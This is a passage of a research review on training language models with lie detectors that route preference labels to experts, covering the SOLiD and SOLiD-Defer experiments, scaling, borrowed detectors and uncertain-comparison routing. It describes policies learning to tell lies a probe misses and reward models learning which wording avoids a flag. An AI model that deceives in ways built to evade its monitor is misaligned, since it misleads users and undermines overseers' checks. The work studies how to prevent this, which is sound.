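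Later evidence suggests that the reference model is also a cause. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest response, and compared this with the policy's undetected deception rate. The correlations between the two were 0.52 to 0.87 for Llama models and 0.73 to 0.94 for Qwen models. A higher TPR was associated with a weaker preference for undetected lies, consistent with the explanation. But the reference model's undetected deception rate also predicted the policy's, and in 12 of 14 sets of runs the two effects did not differ significantly in strength. The researchers caution that these are correlations and that something else, such as model size, could influence all three quantities.

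### What random checks would leave to exploit

The lies that a detector misses share features that a policy can learn to produce, whereas the lies that random checks miss are a representative sample of all lies. Under random checks, the reward model is therefore trained on similar lies that win some comparisons and lose others, and its best fit is an intermediate score for all of them. In that case, only the number of lies the experts review matters.

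This is an inference from how the labels arise, and no experiment has confirmed it in this setting. Cundy and Gleave compare detector routing with random checks only by calculation. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not train a policy on randomly checked labels either. Because the labellers are simulated, the experiment would only require changing the rule for which lies score −1 and then repeating the same training.

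The formulas already introduced give a rough idea of what to expect. The table assumes the labellers' scores from the experiments, a reward model that learns the average preference exactly, β = 0.1 and a reference model that lies 5% of the time. Each comparison pairs a lie with a truthful reply, as in DolusChat.

| Share of lies experts review | Comparisons a lie wins | Reward for a lie minus reward for truth | Predicted share of lies after training |
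|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 64% | 0.57 | 94% |
| 30% | 55% | 0.19 | 26% |
| 38% | 50% | 0.00 | 5% |
| 50% | 43% | −0.30 | 0.3% |

If this is roughly right, random checks also lead to an abrupt change, but it comes when experts review somewhere between 15% and 38% of lies. With detector routing and GRPO, the measured change came at 60% to 75%. Catching a lie through a random check would therefore do more for honesty than catching one with the detector.

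The detector finds lies with far fewer expert labels than random checks need. In the earlier example with 120,000 responses, a 10% lie rate and a cheap detector, 18,000 labels were enough to train the detector and review 80% of lies. The same number of random checks would cover only 15% of lies, and the table predicts a thoroughly dishonest policy at that level. Detector routing is therefore the better choice at that budget, even if it is somewhat risky. With 60,000 labels, a developer could randomly check half of all responses, and the table predicts an honest policy without relying on the detector.

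The case for the detector is stronger with DPO. If DPO policies lie at about the rate at which lies win comparisons, 18,000 labels would give a deception rate of roughly 24% under detector routing and 64% under random checks. DPO seems largely unable to exploit the pattern the detector leaves, so random checks lose their main advantage.

A developer could also have experts check a small random sample of unflagged responses. This would show what the detector misses, but it would do little to remove the incentive to lie. Experts would have to review about 38% of the unflagged responses to stop undetected lies from winning most of their comparisons. In the same example, that means almost 40,000 extra labels, which cancels most of the saving.

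Random checks may have another benefit, though this too is an inference. If they fail because the budget is too small, a developer could still use a detector to discover that the policy lies. The detector played no part in training, so the policy had no reason to learn to pass it. After detector routing fails, the same detector is much less informative.

The argument for random checks is also limited, because the simulated low-cost labeller favours all lies equally, while real people find some lies more convincing than others. Random checks lower the reward for every lie by a similar amount, so an unusually convincing lie could still earn more reward than the truth. For instance, if the low-cost labeller scored one kind of lie at 3, experts would have to review half of those lies before that kind stopped winning most comparisons. If experts also fail to spot some kind of lie, a policy can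 learn to tell it under either method.

### Advice for developers, and its limits

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector in labelling only if its TPR is above 90% on the kind of data being labelled. They also advise developers to prefer off-policy algorithms such as DPO, to keep a strong KL penalty towards a reference model known to be honest, and to monitor the trained policy with checks that were not used in labelling.

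Raising the TPR can require fairly few extra expert labels. The detector caught about 68% of lies at an FPR of 0.1% and about 91% at an FPR of 1%. For 120,000 responses with a 10% lie rate, the first threshold sends about 8,300 responses to experts and the second 12,000. Those 3,700 extra labels would raise the TPR from a level at which GRPO policies mostly lied to one at which they were mostly honest. Catching over 99% of lies required an FPR above 10%, which would raise the number of expert reviews to more than 22,000.

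The advice on the KL penalty may be harder to follow because, as Cundy and Gleave point out, developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller values of β. They also expect larger reward models to learn from fewer examples, so the lies that a detector misses at a 90% TPR might be enough for these models to learn from. But larger models also make detectors more accurate, so the net effect of scale was an open question in 2025, which the 2026 repeat was meant to answer.

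All the results come from one dataset. Cundy and Gleave expect the same three factors to matter elsewhere, but they expect the TPR at which policies turn honest to vary. Developers should therefore treat a TPR of 90% as a rough guide and test their own trained policies.

The simulated labellers' scores were also fixed, whereas real labellers respond to tone, length and many other qualities. Cundy and Gleave suggest using a small language model as the low-cost labeller, since it would be fooled by some lies but not others. This would make the errors more realistic and test whether random checks can cope with unusually convincing lies.

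DolusChat doesn't measure the quality of a response beyond its honesty, so a developer using this dataset could discard the cheap labels and train on the expert ones. The experiments therefore show whether detector routing prevents cheap labels from making a model dishonest, but not how useful the cheap labels are.

The lies in DolusChat are also unusually easy to check, because anyone who reads the whole conversation can identify them. Hollinsworth and colleagues call the setting "somewhat contrived" for this reason in their summary of the 2026 work, and they expect an AI monitor that reads the text to outperform a linear probe there. Probes would be more valuable where the text alone doesn't reveal the lie, but neither set of experiments covers that case.

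## The 2026 repeat: larger models and mismatched detector data

Cundy and Gleave could not say whether detector routing would work better or worse on larger models. Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on models up to 50 times the size of the largest policy trained with GRPO in 2025. When the detector caught at least 80% of lies, larger models ended up more honest. The team also applied detectors trained on one dataset to another, and some wrongly flagged so many truthful responses that random checks would have needed fewer expert labels.

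### Making model sizes comparable

The team trained five models from Meta's Llama family, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and six from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 600 million to 32 billion. They kept the DolusChat conversations, the labellers' scores and the linear probe from 2025. They stored the original weights at low precision so that the largest model would fit on one eight-processor machine. Because this added noise, they replaced GRPO with CISPO, a variant that tolerates it better. On the 70-billion-parameter model, low and normal precision gave the same deception rates within the error bars.

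Cundy and Gleave had fixed β, the weight of the KL penalty, but the same β lets models of different sizes move different distances from their reference models. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead set a target KL divergence of 0.15. A controller measured the divergence during training, raising β when the divergence was above the target and lowering β when it was below. In the runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the median β was between 0.09 and 0.20, so the penalty was mostly stronger than the 0.1 used in 2025. As a check, the team repeated the Llama runs with a fixed β, and the divergences varied widely but the rates of undetected deception hardly changed.

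The team tested each policy on 200 new prompts, with GPT-4o judging honesty under the stricter instructions described earlier. A lie counted as undetected if the detector scored it below 0.999, regardless of the threshold used for labelling. In principle, this rate could fall because the detector improves, even if the policy keeps lying. At TPRs of 90% and above, however, detected lies were also fairly rare, so the undetected rate is close to the total rate of lying.

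The detector used the original model's activations, not those of the trained policy. This might have hidden a problem, so the team retrained the detector on the policies' activations for two of the Llama models. The undetected deception rates changed by no more than the variation between runs.

### Larger models lied less when the detector was good

At a TPR of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. The 14% figure comes from a single training run, and another run might have given a different rate. Even for that run, the true rate could be between about 10% and 20% because of sampling error with 200 prompts.

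The trend across all sizes is better evidence than a comparison of only the smallest and largest. The team used the Jonckheere-Terpstra test, which checks whether a quantity tends to fall as an ordered variable rises, without assuming the relationship is linear.

| Detector's TPR | Llama, 1B to 405B | Qwen, 0.6B to 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | Falls, but only just significant (p = 0.041), and only with the single 405B run | No significant trend |
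| 80% | Falls (p ≤ 0.003 even without 405B) | Falls (p < 0.01) |
| 90% and 99% | Falls (p ≤ 0.003 even without 405B) | Falls (p < 0.001) |

When the detector was weak, the larger model lied almost as often as the smaller one. In runs where the models learned from their own responses and the detector's TPR was about 60%, the 8-billion-parameter policy lied on 84% of test prompts and the 70-billion-parameter policy on 78%.

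In one example, the detector missed a large model's lie. An activist called Sarah asks an AI assistant whether her protest against a technology company is on track. The assistant's instructions mention that the company has obtained her personal data because she used a café's unsecured wifi. A 70-billion-parameter policy trained with a TPR of 80% told her she was doing well and warned her about police patrols and counter-protesters, but left out the leak. The detector scored this reply 0.0009. A policy trained with a TPR of 90% told her about the leak, and the detector scored its honest reply 0.0043, slightly higher than the lie.

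Deception also rose more gradually as the TPR fell than it had in 2025. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the most likely reasons are the KL controller and the reward model's shorter training, which took two passes through the data instead of four. Their fixed-β runs gave similar rates to the controlled ones, so the shorter training seems to be the main reason. If so, the sharp change in the 2025 results partly reflects how thoroughly the reward model had learned the labels.

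### Better detectors, but also better reward models

Cundy and Gleave had predicted that larger models would make better detectors, and that larger reward models would be better at learning which lies the detector misses. Both effects appeared. Detectors were very accurate at every size, with AUCs above 0.98, and false alarms tended to fall as models grew. At TPRs of 80% and below, larger reward models more often scored an undetected lie above an honest response. At higher TPRs this preference showed no significant trend with size, presumably because the labels contained too few undetected lies for even a large reward model to learn from. The 34% and 14% figures therefore come from the condition where the harmful effect of size was weakest.

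Cooney and colleagues found a similar improvement in detectors across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Four types of detector all did better on more capable models when a prompt had asked for the lies, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. But the DolusChat detectors missed nearly all unprompted lies, and did no better on the 70-billion-parameter model than on the 8-billion one.

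If larger reward models favour undetected lies more, or at best equally, something else must make the larger policies more honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues looked at the reference model, which is the starting point for reinforcement learning. They fitted this equation to the results:

policy's undetected deception = a + b₁ × (reward model's preference for undetected lies) + b₂ × (reference model's undetected deception)

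They rescaled both predictors to the same spread to make b₁ and b₂ comparable, and fitted the equation separately to 14 sets of runs. Both coefficients were positive in every set. In the two sets where the coefficients differed significantly, both from Llama models, the reward model's preference had a coefficient of 0.80 or more and the reference model had no clear effect.

The other 12 sets showed no significant difference, but this is only weak evidence that the two factors matter equally, because some sets contained fewer than ten runs, too few to detect even a large difference between the coefficients. The results are also correlational, though the team checked that each predictor still mattered among runs with similar values of the other. A direct test would start the same model from an honest reference and a dishonest one, then train both with the same reward model.

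Before any of this training, the smallest models deceived on around 80% of test prompts, partly because they invented facts, while the largest did so on less than 20%. The 405-billion-parameter model's final rate of 14% is therefore probably close to its starting rate. Staying that low is still an achievement for a model trained on labels that reward undetected lies, but the change is much smaller than the fall from 34% to 14% suggests.

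The team did not compare detector routing with random checks. Large models would start out honest under random checks too, and might well stay that way with enough checks. The trend therefore shows that detector routing can keep working as models grow, but not that it improves relative to random checks.

### False alarms when the detector comes from another dataset

In the main experiments, the detector learned from the same kind of conversations that it later screened. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried borrowed detectors, trained on two other datasets:

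- MASK contains about 1,000 examples in which instructions put pressure on a model to lie. In one, a phone maker's chatbot knows about a battery defect, and a customer asks whether there is one.
- TrueFalseFacts contains 612 short statements, half of them false, such as "The largest flower in the world is the daisy."

Policies trained with the borrowed detectors were about as honest as those trained with the matched one, especially at high TPRs and on larger models. This is expected under the labelling rules, because a false alarm wastes an expert label but doesn't make the label wrong.

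Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, with the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, the matched detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful responses for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen, far fewer than the borrowed detectors did.

The label-count formula converts each false positive rate into a number of expert reviews. The table assumes 120,000 responses, of which 12,000 are lies, and leaves out the cost of training the detector. Every detector catches 10,800 of the lies, so the review counts differ only in the number of false positives.

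| Detector | FPR | Truthful responses reviewed | Total expert labels | Share of reviewed responses that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, matched | 0.3% | 324 | 11,124 | 97% |
| Qwen, matched | 1.9% | 2,052 | 12,852 | 84% |
| Llama, MASK | 3.7% | 3,996 | 14,796 | 73% |
| Llama, TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 15,120 | 25,920 | 42% |
| Qwen, MASK (lower rate) | 43% | 46,440 | 57,240 | 19% |
| Qwen, MASK (higher rate) | 67% | 72,360 | 83,160 | 13% |

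Random checks need 40,000 labels, so, as before, routing loses its advantage at a false positive rate of about 27%. The stricter count, which requires lies to lose most comparisons, raises this limit to about 32%. Both Qwen detectors have false positive rates well above that.

The limit also depends on the lie rate. Routing can tolerate an FPR of about 33% when the lie rate is 1%, but only about 9% when it is 30%, because the lies then fill most of the budget.

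Even the worst of these detectors is somewhat better than chance at finding lies, since 13% of the responses it flags are deceptive, compared with 10% of all responses. It becomes uneconomic because experts have to review everything it flags. With 57,240 labels, routing with the better Qwen detector would cover 90% of lies, compared with 48% for random checks. But a developer who only needs to cover a third of lies can do so with far fewer random checks.

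The developer can spot the problem before paying for any reviews by running the detector over the whole dataset and counting the flags. If the detector flags more than a third of all responses, routing will need more expert labels than the 40,000 random checks, whatever the lie rate.

Choosing the threshold is harder. The team could measure the TPR because they knew which DolusChat responses were lies. A developer without that information wouldn't know which threshold catches 90% of lies. Estimating a TPR to within about six percentage points takes roughly 100 known lies, and finding that many takes roughly 1,000 random expert readings if 10% of responses are lies.

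The borrowed MASK detector would still need far fewer labels than a matched Llama detector trained from scratch. It would need about 15,800, including the 1,000 readings for its threshold, while the matched detector would need about 41,100, including the 30,000 readings needed to find 3,000 training lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to match the detector's data to the task. That is clearly right for Qwen, but for Llama, borrowing would have been the better choice because of the labels it saves.

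### Responses that the model wrote itself

A mismatch can also arise within one dataset. The DolusChat replies came from other AI systems, but developers often collect labels on responses from the model they are training. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model to write its own truthful and deceptive replies to the DolusChat prompts. They then tested all four combinations of detector data and training data on the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

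Detectors did worst when trained on other systems' text and applied to the model's own responses. On the 8-billion-parameter model, such a detector wrongly flagged more than half of truthful responses at high TPRs, which would waste more than 54,000 expert labels in the example above. A detector trained on the model's own text and applied to other systems' responses caused almost as many false alarms on the 70-billion-parameter model.

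The FPR was lowest when both sets of text came from other systems. The team suggests that those replies are shorter and follow instructions more cleanly, which makes them easier for a probe to classify. When both sets came from the 70-billion-parameter model itself, the FPR was about as low up to a TPR of 90%. So a developer who collects labels on a model's own responses should also train the detector on that model's responses.

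The source of the text had less effect on honesty. At 70 billion parameters, differences between the four combinations were mostly too small to distinguish from noise. At 8 billion, policies were less honest when they learned from the model's own responses, whichever detector the team used.

These results may be too favourable, because most of the models' own lies came from instructions to deceive. Some published examples are theatrical, with stage directions for a nervous laugh or a lowered voice. A probe could separate such replies from truthful ones without learning much about deception.

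### Why detectors transfer badly

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists several features that earlier probes had picked up instead of deception, including negation, writing style and how probable the text was. If truthful replies in one dataset often contain "not" or "unfortunately", a probe may associate those words with honesty. It will then make systematic mistakes on a dataset where those words appear in lies.

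A probe can do worse than chance on data unlike its training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model each had an AUC above 0.95 on their own kind of data. But a probe trained on lies told where the usual expectation of honesty is reversed had an AUC of about 0.28 on five other types of true and false statements, so it usually ranked the true ones as more deceptive. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

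Larger models and more data of the same kind do little to help detectors recognize unfamiliar kinds of lie. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a 25-fold increase in model size raised the AUC on unfamiliar kinds by only 0.030 on average. By comparison, moving from familiar to unfamiliar kinds lowered the AUC by 0.18 to 0.49 for probes trained on 3,000 examples from a Llama model. Performance on unfamiliar kinds held steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined, while performance on the familiar kind kept improving. A developer who pays experts to find thousands of lies of one kind may therefore end up with a detector that works less well on other kinds.

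Variety seems more promising, though the evidence is mixed. Hopkins and colleagues found that more varied data did not help their fine-tuned detectors with new types of lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results from a much larger collection, drawn from 28 groups of datasets. More training data improved detection on tasks unlike any in the collection. Almost all the text came from other models, yet the probes worked on responses the tested models had written themselves.

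In one test on models that deny a hidden goal, a large probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of truthful denials, using a threshold carried over from its training data. A detector that did as well on preference data would flag about 14,500 of the 120,000 responses for expert review. The team tested these probes as monitors and has not yet used them to route preference labels to experts.

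### Ordinary pairs and reasoning models

Every comparison in the 2026 experiments paired a truthful response with a lie, as in 2025. Suppose a developer instead pairs 120,000 responses at random, and 10% of them are lies. About 81% of the 60,000 pairs would contain two truthful responses, 1% would contain two lies, and only 18%, or about 10,800 pairs, would compare a truthful response with a lie.

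At a TPR of 90%, about 1,080 of those pairs would contain an undetected lie, compared with 6,000 if every pair were mixed. The reward model would have fewer chances to learn what gets past the detector, but also fewer to learn that honesty is better. The experiments can't show which effect would matter more. They also don't show how well a reward model learns about honesty when most of its labels concern other qualities.

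The team also did not test reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect that this reasoning could make lies harder for a probe to find, but it also gives a monitor more to read. Cooney and colleagues' results support both points. Their activation probes did poorly on the reasoning models trained to hide something, while an AI judge that read the reasoning reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.82. The judge had an advantage because the researchers had used the same written reasoning to confirm that the models were lying.

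Cooney and colleagues also compared versions of one hidden behaviour, in which a model conceals what it believes about the user's gender. Their better probe detected the lie well when a prompt asked for it but not when training had instilled it. Preference data for a reasoning model may contain lies instilled by earlier training, and a detector tested only on prompted lies could miss many of them.

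## Accepting the detector's verdict without expert review

When a detector suits the data, nearly all of its flags are correct, so expert review mostly confirms them. SOLiD-Defer skips this review and gives every flagged response a score of −1, whether or not it is a lie. The low-cost labeller judges the rest. The developer needs experts only to train the detector. In most tests so far, the resulting policies were about as honest as those trained with expert review, but nobody has measured whether their answers were as useful.

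### What the developer saves

In the main 2025 example, with 60,000 lies, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, routing sends 48,600 flagged responses to experts. Cundy and Gleave count all these reviews as saved under SOLiD-Defer, so the total number of expert labels falls from 54,600 to the 6,000 used to train the detector.

The saving is smaller when lies are rare, because most of the labels are then used to find lies for training the detector. With a detector that needs 300 known lies, SOLiD-Defer would reduce the total from 18,000 labels to 3,000 at a 10% lie rate, but only from 36,900 to 30,000 at 1%. Random checks need 40,000 labels, so SOLiD-Defer would need fewer at any lie rate above 0.75%, whereas routing loses its advantage over random checks when lies are very common.

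### What happens to truthful responses that the detector flags

Under SOLiD-Defer, a false alarm lowers the truthful response's score from 1 to −1, whereas under routing it only wastes an expert's time. The table shows how this changes the chance that a lie beats the truthful response it is paired with.

| Lie | Truthful response | Lie wins, routing | Lie wins, SOLiD-Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not flagged | 12% | 12% |
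| Flagged | Flagged | 12% | 50% |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | 73% | 73% |
| Not flagged | Flagged | 73% | 95% |

False alarms at an FPR of 1% have little effect on average. With a TPR of 80%, they raise the share of comparisons that lies win from 24.2% to 24.5%, assuming that the detector's errors on the two responses are independent.

Cundy and Gleave were more worried about what the reward model could learn from the false alarms. Under routing, truthful responses score 1 whether or not the detector flags them, so only the lies carry information about the detector. Under SOLiD-Defer, truthful responses score −1 if the detector flags them and 1 if it doesn't, so the reward model can also learn from them which wording triggers the detector. A policy could then exploit this to write lies that pass.

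Raising the TPR therefore leaves fewer undetected lies to learn from but creates more false alarms. The table applies Cundy and Gleave's reported detection rates to their 58,500 training conversations, each with one lie and one truthful response.

| TPR | FPR | Lies not flagged | Truthful responses flagged | Total detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.1% | 18,720 | 59 | 18,779 |
| 91% | 1% | 5,265 | 585 | 5,850 |
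| 99% | 10% | 585 | 5,850 | 6,435 |
| 99.8% | 25% | 117 | 14,625 | 14,742 |

Under routing, the reward model can learn about the detector's errors only from unflagged lies, which become fewer as the TPR rises. Under SOLiD-Defer, it can learn from both unflagged lies and false positives, and the total number of these errors starts to rise again somewhere above a TPR of 90%.

More information about the detector doesn't always lead to more lying. Cundy and Gleave point out that if the detector caught every lie but also flagged many truthful responses, the best policy would be to tell the truth in words that the detector doesn't flag. The risk is greater when some lies go undetected, so the model can learn that lying is sometimes rewarded, and when there are enough false alarms for it to learn how to avoid a flag.

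### The 2025 and 2026 results

The 2025 results seemed to fit this account. Cundy and Gleave repeated their GRPO experiments with the new scores, and at TPRs of 50% to 90% the pattern was much the same as under routing, though slightly noisier. Most responses were honest at TPRs of 80% to 90%, but deception rose again above 90%.

However, much of that rise seems to come from a single policy, trained at a TPR of 95%, which lied far more than the others. Cundy and Gleave suggest that false alarms could have helped its reward model, but they call the results preliminary. With so few runs at each setting, that policy's high rate of lying could also be due to chance.

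Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see the rise when they compared SOLiD-Defer with routing on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At TPRs of 90% and above, both methods left roughly 10–20% of responses as undetected lies. They attribute this result to false alarms staying rare. Even when they set the threshold to catch every lie, a detector on the 8-billion-parameter model flagged only 10.3% of truthful responses, and the rest kept their normal score.

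Results at lower TPRs were noisier. Ordinary variation between training runs is a more likely cause than the punishment of truthful responses, which is unlikely because at those thresholds the detector flags hardly any truthful responses and the two methods produce almost the same labels.

The team reports no statistically significant increase in deception without expert review, but this doesn't show that the methods are equally good. They ran only one random seed for most variants and tested each policy on 200 prompts. A single comparison of that size could easily miss the difference between a policy that lies in 15% of responses and one that lies in 20%.

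The 2026 reward models also trained for half as long as the 2025 ones, which may have given them less opportunity to learn patterns in the detector's verdicts. Longer runs at a TPR of 95%, with several seeds, would show whether the 2025 outlier was due to chance.

### Can it withstand many false alarms?

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried SOLiD-Defer with a detector trained on MASK, the dataset about models under pressure to lie. At a TPR of 99%, this detector wrongly flagged about half of truthful responses on the 8-billion-parameter model. The rate of undetected deception still stayed close to the rate under routing. They conclude in the appendix that SOLiD-Defer works about as well as routing even with this many false alarms.

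Hollinsworth and colleagues are more cautious in their own summary, writing that the match between the two methods is "contingent on the low false-positive rate" and that a mismatched detector could raise that rate enough that the methods no longer match. They recommend SOLiD-Defer to developers with a tight labelling budget, but call it nearly free only when the false-positive rate is low.

The appendix reports a measurement of honesty in one set of experiments. The summary's warning follows from how the labels work, since the two methods differ only in how they treat false alarms. The summary doesn't cite a case in which a high false positive rate made a policy less honest.

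The scores may explain why honesty could persist at an FPR of 50%. Because the detector catches 99% of lies, a wrongly flagged truthful response is almost always compared with a lie that is also flagged. Both score −1, so the label is random. Such labels weaken the preference for honesty without reversing it. Overall, lies would win about 31% of comparisons, compared with 13% under routing.

Hollinsworth and colleagues offer another possible reason, which they did not test. The detector may flag plainly honest responses less often than ambiguous ones, giving them higher scores on average, which would push the policy towards plainer honesty.

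This approach must still fail if the detector's false positive rate is high enough. On Qwen models, the false positive rate of detectors trained on MASK approached 100% at the highest true positive rates. If a detector flags everything, every comparison is decided at random and the labels contain no information about honesty. The published test of SOLiD-Defer with a borrowed detector covers only Llama models.

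### Honest answers may still get worse

False alarms could do the most damage to the usefulness of the answers, which neither account measures. A truthful response scores −1 if flagged and 1 if not, regardless of how helpful it is. DolusChat doesn't measure quality, so it can't reveal this problem.

In randomly paired data with a 10% lie rate, 81% of comparisons are between two truthful responses. The label for such a pair should depend on which answer is better. But if the detector flags only one of the two, the flagged answer loses 88% of the time, whatever its quality.

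| FPR | Share of all pairs with two truthful responses, one of them flagged |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 40.5% |

At an FPR of 50%, detector mistakes would largely determine two fifths of all labels. A policy trained on the labels might stay honest but learn little about what makes an answer helpful. The appendix's result and the summary's warning could both be right if a high FPR harms helpfulness before it harms honesty.

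Some false alarms would also favour a particular style. A detector that associates "unfortunately" with honesty is more likely to flag a truthful answer that gives good news cheerfully. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, even under routing, their smallest Qwen model opened nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately", often followed by "I must inform you". Many of these responses were truthful, but the habit suggests the reward model had learned to reward a phrase. SOLiD-Defer could strengthen such habits by punishing truthful answers that lack the phrase.

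The team asked an AI judge to look for odd text and repeated templates, and the scores were mostly low. This check can detect formulaic answers but not unhelpful ones. The team did not study how the training affected the models' broader capabilities.

Researchers have included such checks when training on a probe's output for a different purpose. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to correct its own factual errors. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims, and the model chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes, trained on the verdicts of a stronger model that could search the web, scored the retractions and corrections. Each score cost about one ninetieth as much as asking the stronger model.

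The team calculated the reward by multiplying each probe score by separate ratings for legibility and relevance, so a garbled or irrelevant reply received a low reward even if its probe score was high. The full system, which also picked the best of 32 attempted corrections, reduced invented claims by 58% without lowering the model's performance on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the policy making fewer errors in the first place, and the rest came from correcting errors as the model wrote.

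These results show that a developer can reward quality separately and test for it afterwards, but they concern factual errors, so they don't show that SOLiD-Defer would preserve usefulness. In SOLiD-Defer, the low-cost labeller could judge quality, as long as a flag lowered a response's score without erasing differences between good and bad answers.

### Experts for the uncertain cases

Cundy and Gleave suggest a compromise in which the developer accepts the detector's verdict on responses with extremely high or low scores and asks an expert about the rest. They have not tested it. SOLiD already sends low-scoring responses to the low-cost labeller, so the main change would be to mark down the highest-scoring responses automatically.

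Their published detection rates allow a rough estimate. Suppose 10% of 120,000 responses are lies. One threshold catches 91% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%, and a stricter one catches 68% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The developer marks down everything above the stricter threshold and sends responses between the two thresholds to experts.

| | Routing | Partial deference | SOLiD-Defer |
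|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses that experts review | 12,000 | 3,732 | 0 |
| Truthful responses marked down | 0 | 108 | 1,080 |
| Lies marked down | 10,920 | 10,920 | 10,920 |

Partial deference, which accepts the detector's verdict above the stricter threshold and sends responses between the two thresholds to experts, would avoid 69% of the expert reviews and 90% of the wrongful punishments. Experts would have to read about 77 responses above the stricter threshold to keep one truthful response from being punished, compared with four between the thresholds. These figures exclude the labels for training the detector, which would be the same under all three methods.

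A similar rule has worked in a different task. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to find prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The system accepts the probe's verdict when its score is below one threshold or above a higher one, and sends the prompts in between to a language model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to the language model, its error rate was lower than with the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

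Saving expert labels differs in two ways from the problem Kramár and colleagues studied. The language model in their system makes mistakes that the probe can offset, whereas the SOLiD experiments treat the expert's judgement of honesty as correct, so partial deference could save money but not improve on the expert's labels. Their prompts also came from fixed test sets, while a policy in training keeps changing its responses in ways that increase its reward. Such a policy resembles an attacker who adapts to the system, and Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did little to stop attackers of that kind.

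Setting the stricter threshold also takes care, because the detector's scores are not reliable probabilities. In the 2025 experiments, about a fifth of lies scored below 0.999, so a score that looks extreme may be ordinary. A developer has to choose the threshold using responses that experts have already labelled, and measuring an FPR of 0.1% takes thousands of truthful ones. Cundy and Gleave had only about 300 conversations and could not set their strictest thresholds precisely. At a 10% lie rate, though, the search for 300 training lies also turns up about 2,700 truthful responses, which the developer could use to set the threshold.

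Some expert review of automatic verdicts would still be worthwhile. Under routing, experts soon notice if most flagged responses are truthful, but under SOLiD-Defer nobody reads them. Reading 200 flagged responses chosen at random would estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, the share that are truthful, and would reveal a badly mismatched detector before its mistakes entered the training labels. It would not reveal lies the detector missed.

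## Sending uncertain comparisons to a costly AI judge

A developer can send an expensive labeller the comparisons on which the cheap labeller is uncertain, instead of looking for lies. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested this against random checks with the same number of expensive labels. They also trained policies with each method, which the lie-detector studies did not do. Choosing uncertain comparisons raised labelling accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points over random choice. The gain in the trained policies was smaller, and chance could explain much of it. The study measured the general quality of responses, and there are good reasons to doubt that the method would find convincing lies.

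The low-cost labeller in these experiments is a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The high-cost labeller is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A labeller can be unsure for two different reasons. Suppose two replies to a request for holiday ideas are both accurate, but one is short and the other detailed. People will differ over which is better, and collecting more labels won't make them agree. Statisticians call this irreducible (or aleatoric) uncertainty. Suppose instead that a reward model trained on everyday chat has to compare two proofs in number theory. Only one proof is correct, but the model has seen nothing like either. More training data would help, so this uncertainty is reducible (or epistemic).

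Xu and colleagues argue that only reducible uncertainty justifies an expensive call to the judge. A strong judge may well recognize the correct proof, but its verdict on the holiday replies would be one more opinion. The reward model's prediction alone can't distinguish the two cases, since a predicted 50% chance could mean either that people disagree or that the model hasn't learned enough to predict which response they prefer.

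In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) tested this argument on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people. An AI judge predicted how the labels would divide, and a tenth of the pairs then received extra human labels. Choosing pairs by reducible uncertainty removed 15.0 units of prediction error, while choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2. Simply choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far did almost as well as using reducible uncertainty, removing 14.3 units.

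The judge's own confidence ratings were no use. In another of Lail's experiments, a judge predicted the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information, and 15 when the description was detailed and the judge's predictions were nearly perfect.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a comparison is

Xu and colleagues trained their reward model on 6,766 pairs with human preference labels. The model takes a prompt and two responses together and predicts the difference in their rewards. Most reward models score one response at a time, which makes their uncertainty hard to define. Adding five points to the score of every response to the same prompt changes no preference, so two such models can give very different scores and still produce the same preferences.

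To measure reducible uncertainty, the team used a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process), which estimates how far a comparison lies from the training data. The language model first condenses the comparison into a vector h, its activations at the last token. A fixed random transformation then turns h into D = 4,096 features:

φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b)

W and b contain random numbers that never change. Trained weights β combine the features into a raw reward difference, g = φ(h)ᵀβ. After training, one more pass through the data builds a matrix C that records which features the training pairs covered:

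C⁻¹ = τI + the sum over training pairs i of σ(pᵢ)(1 − σ(pᵢ)) · φᵢφᵢᵀ

Here φᵢ is the feature vector of training pair i, pᵢ is the reward difference predicted for it, σ is the logistic function used earlier, I is the identity matrix, and τ is a small constant (0.001). The uncertainty of a new comparison and its final predicted reward difference are

u = √(1 + λ · φ(h)ᵀ C φ(h)) and p = g / u

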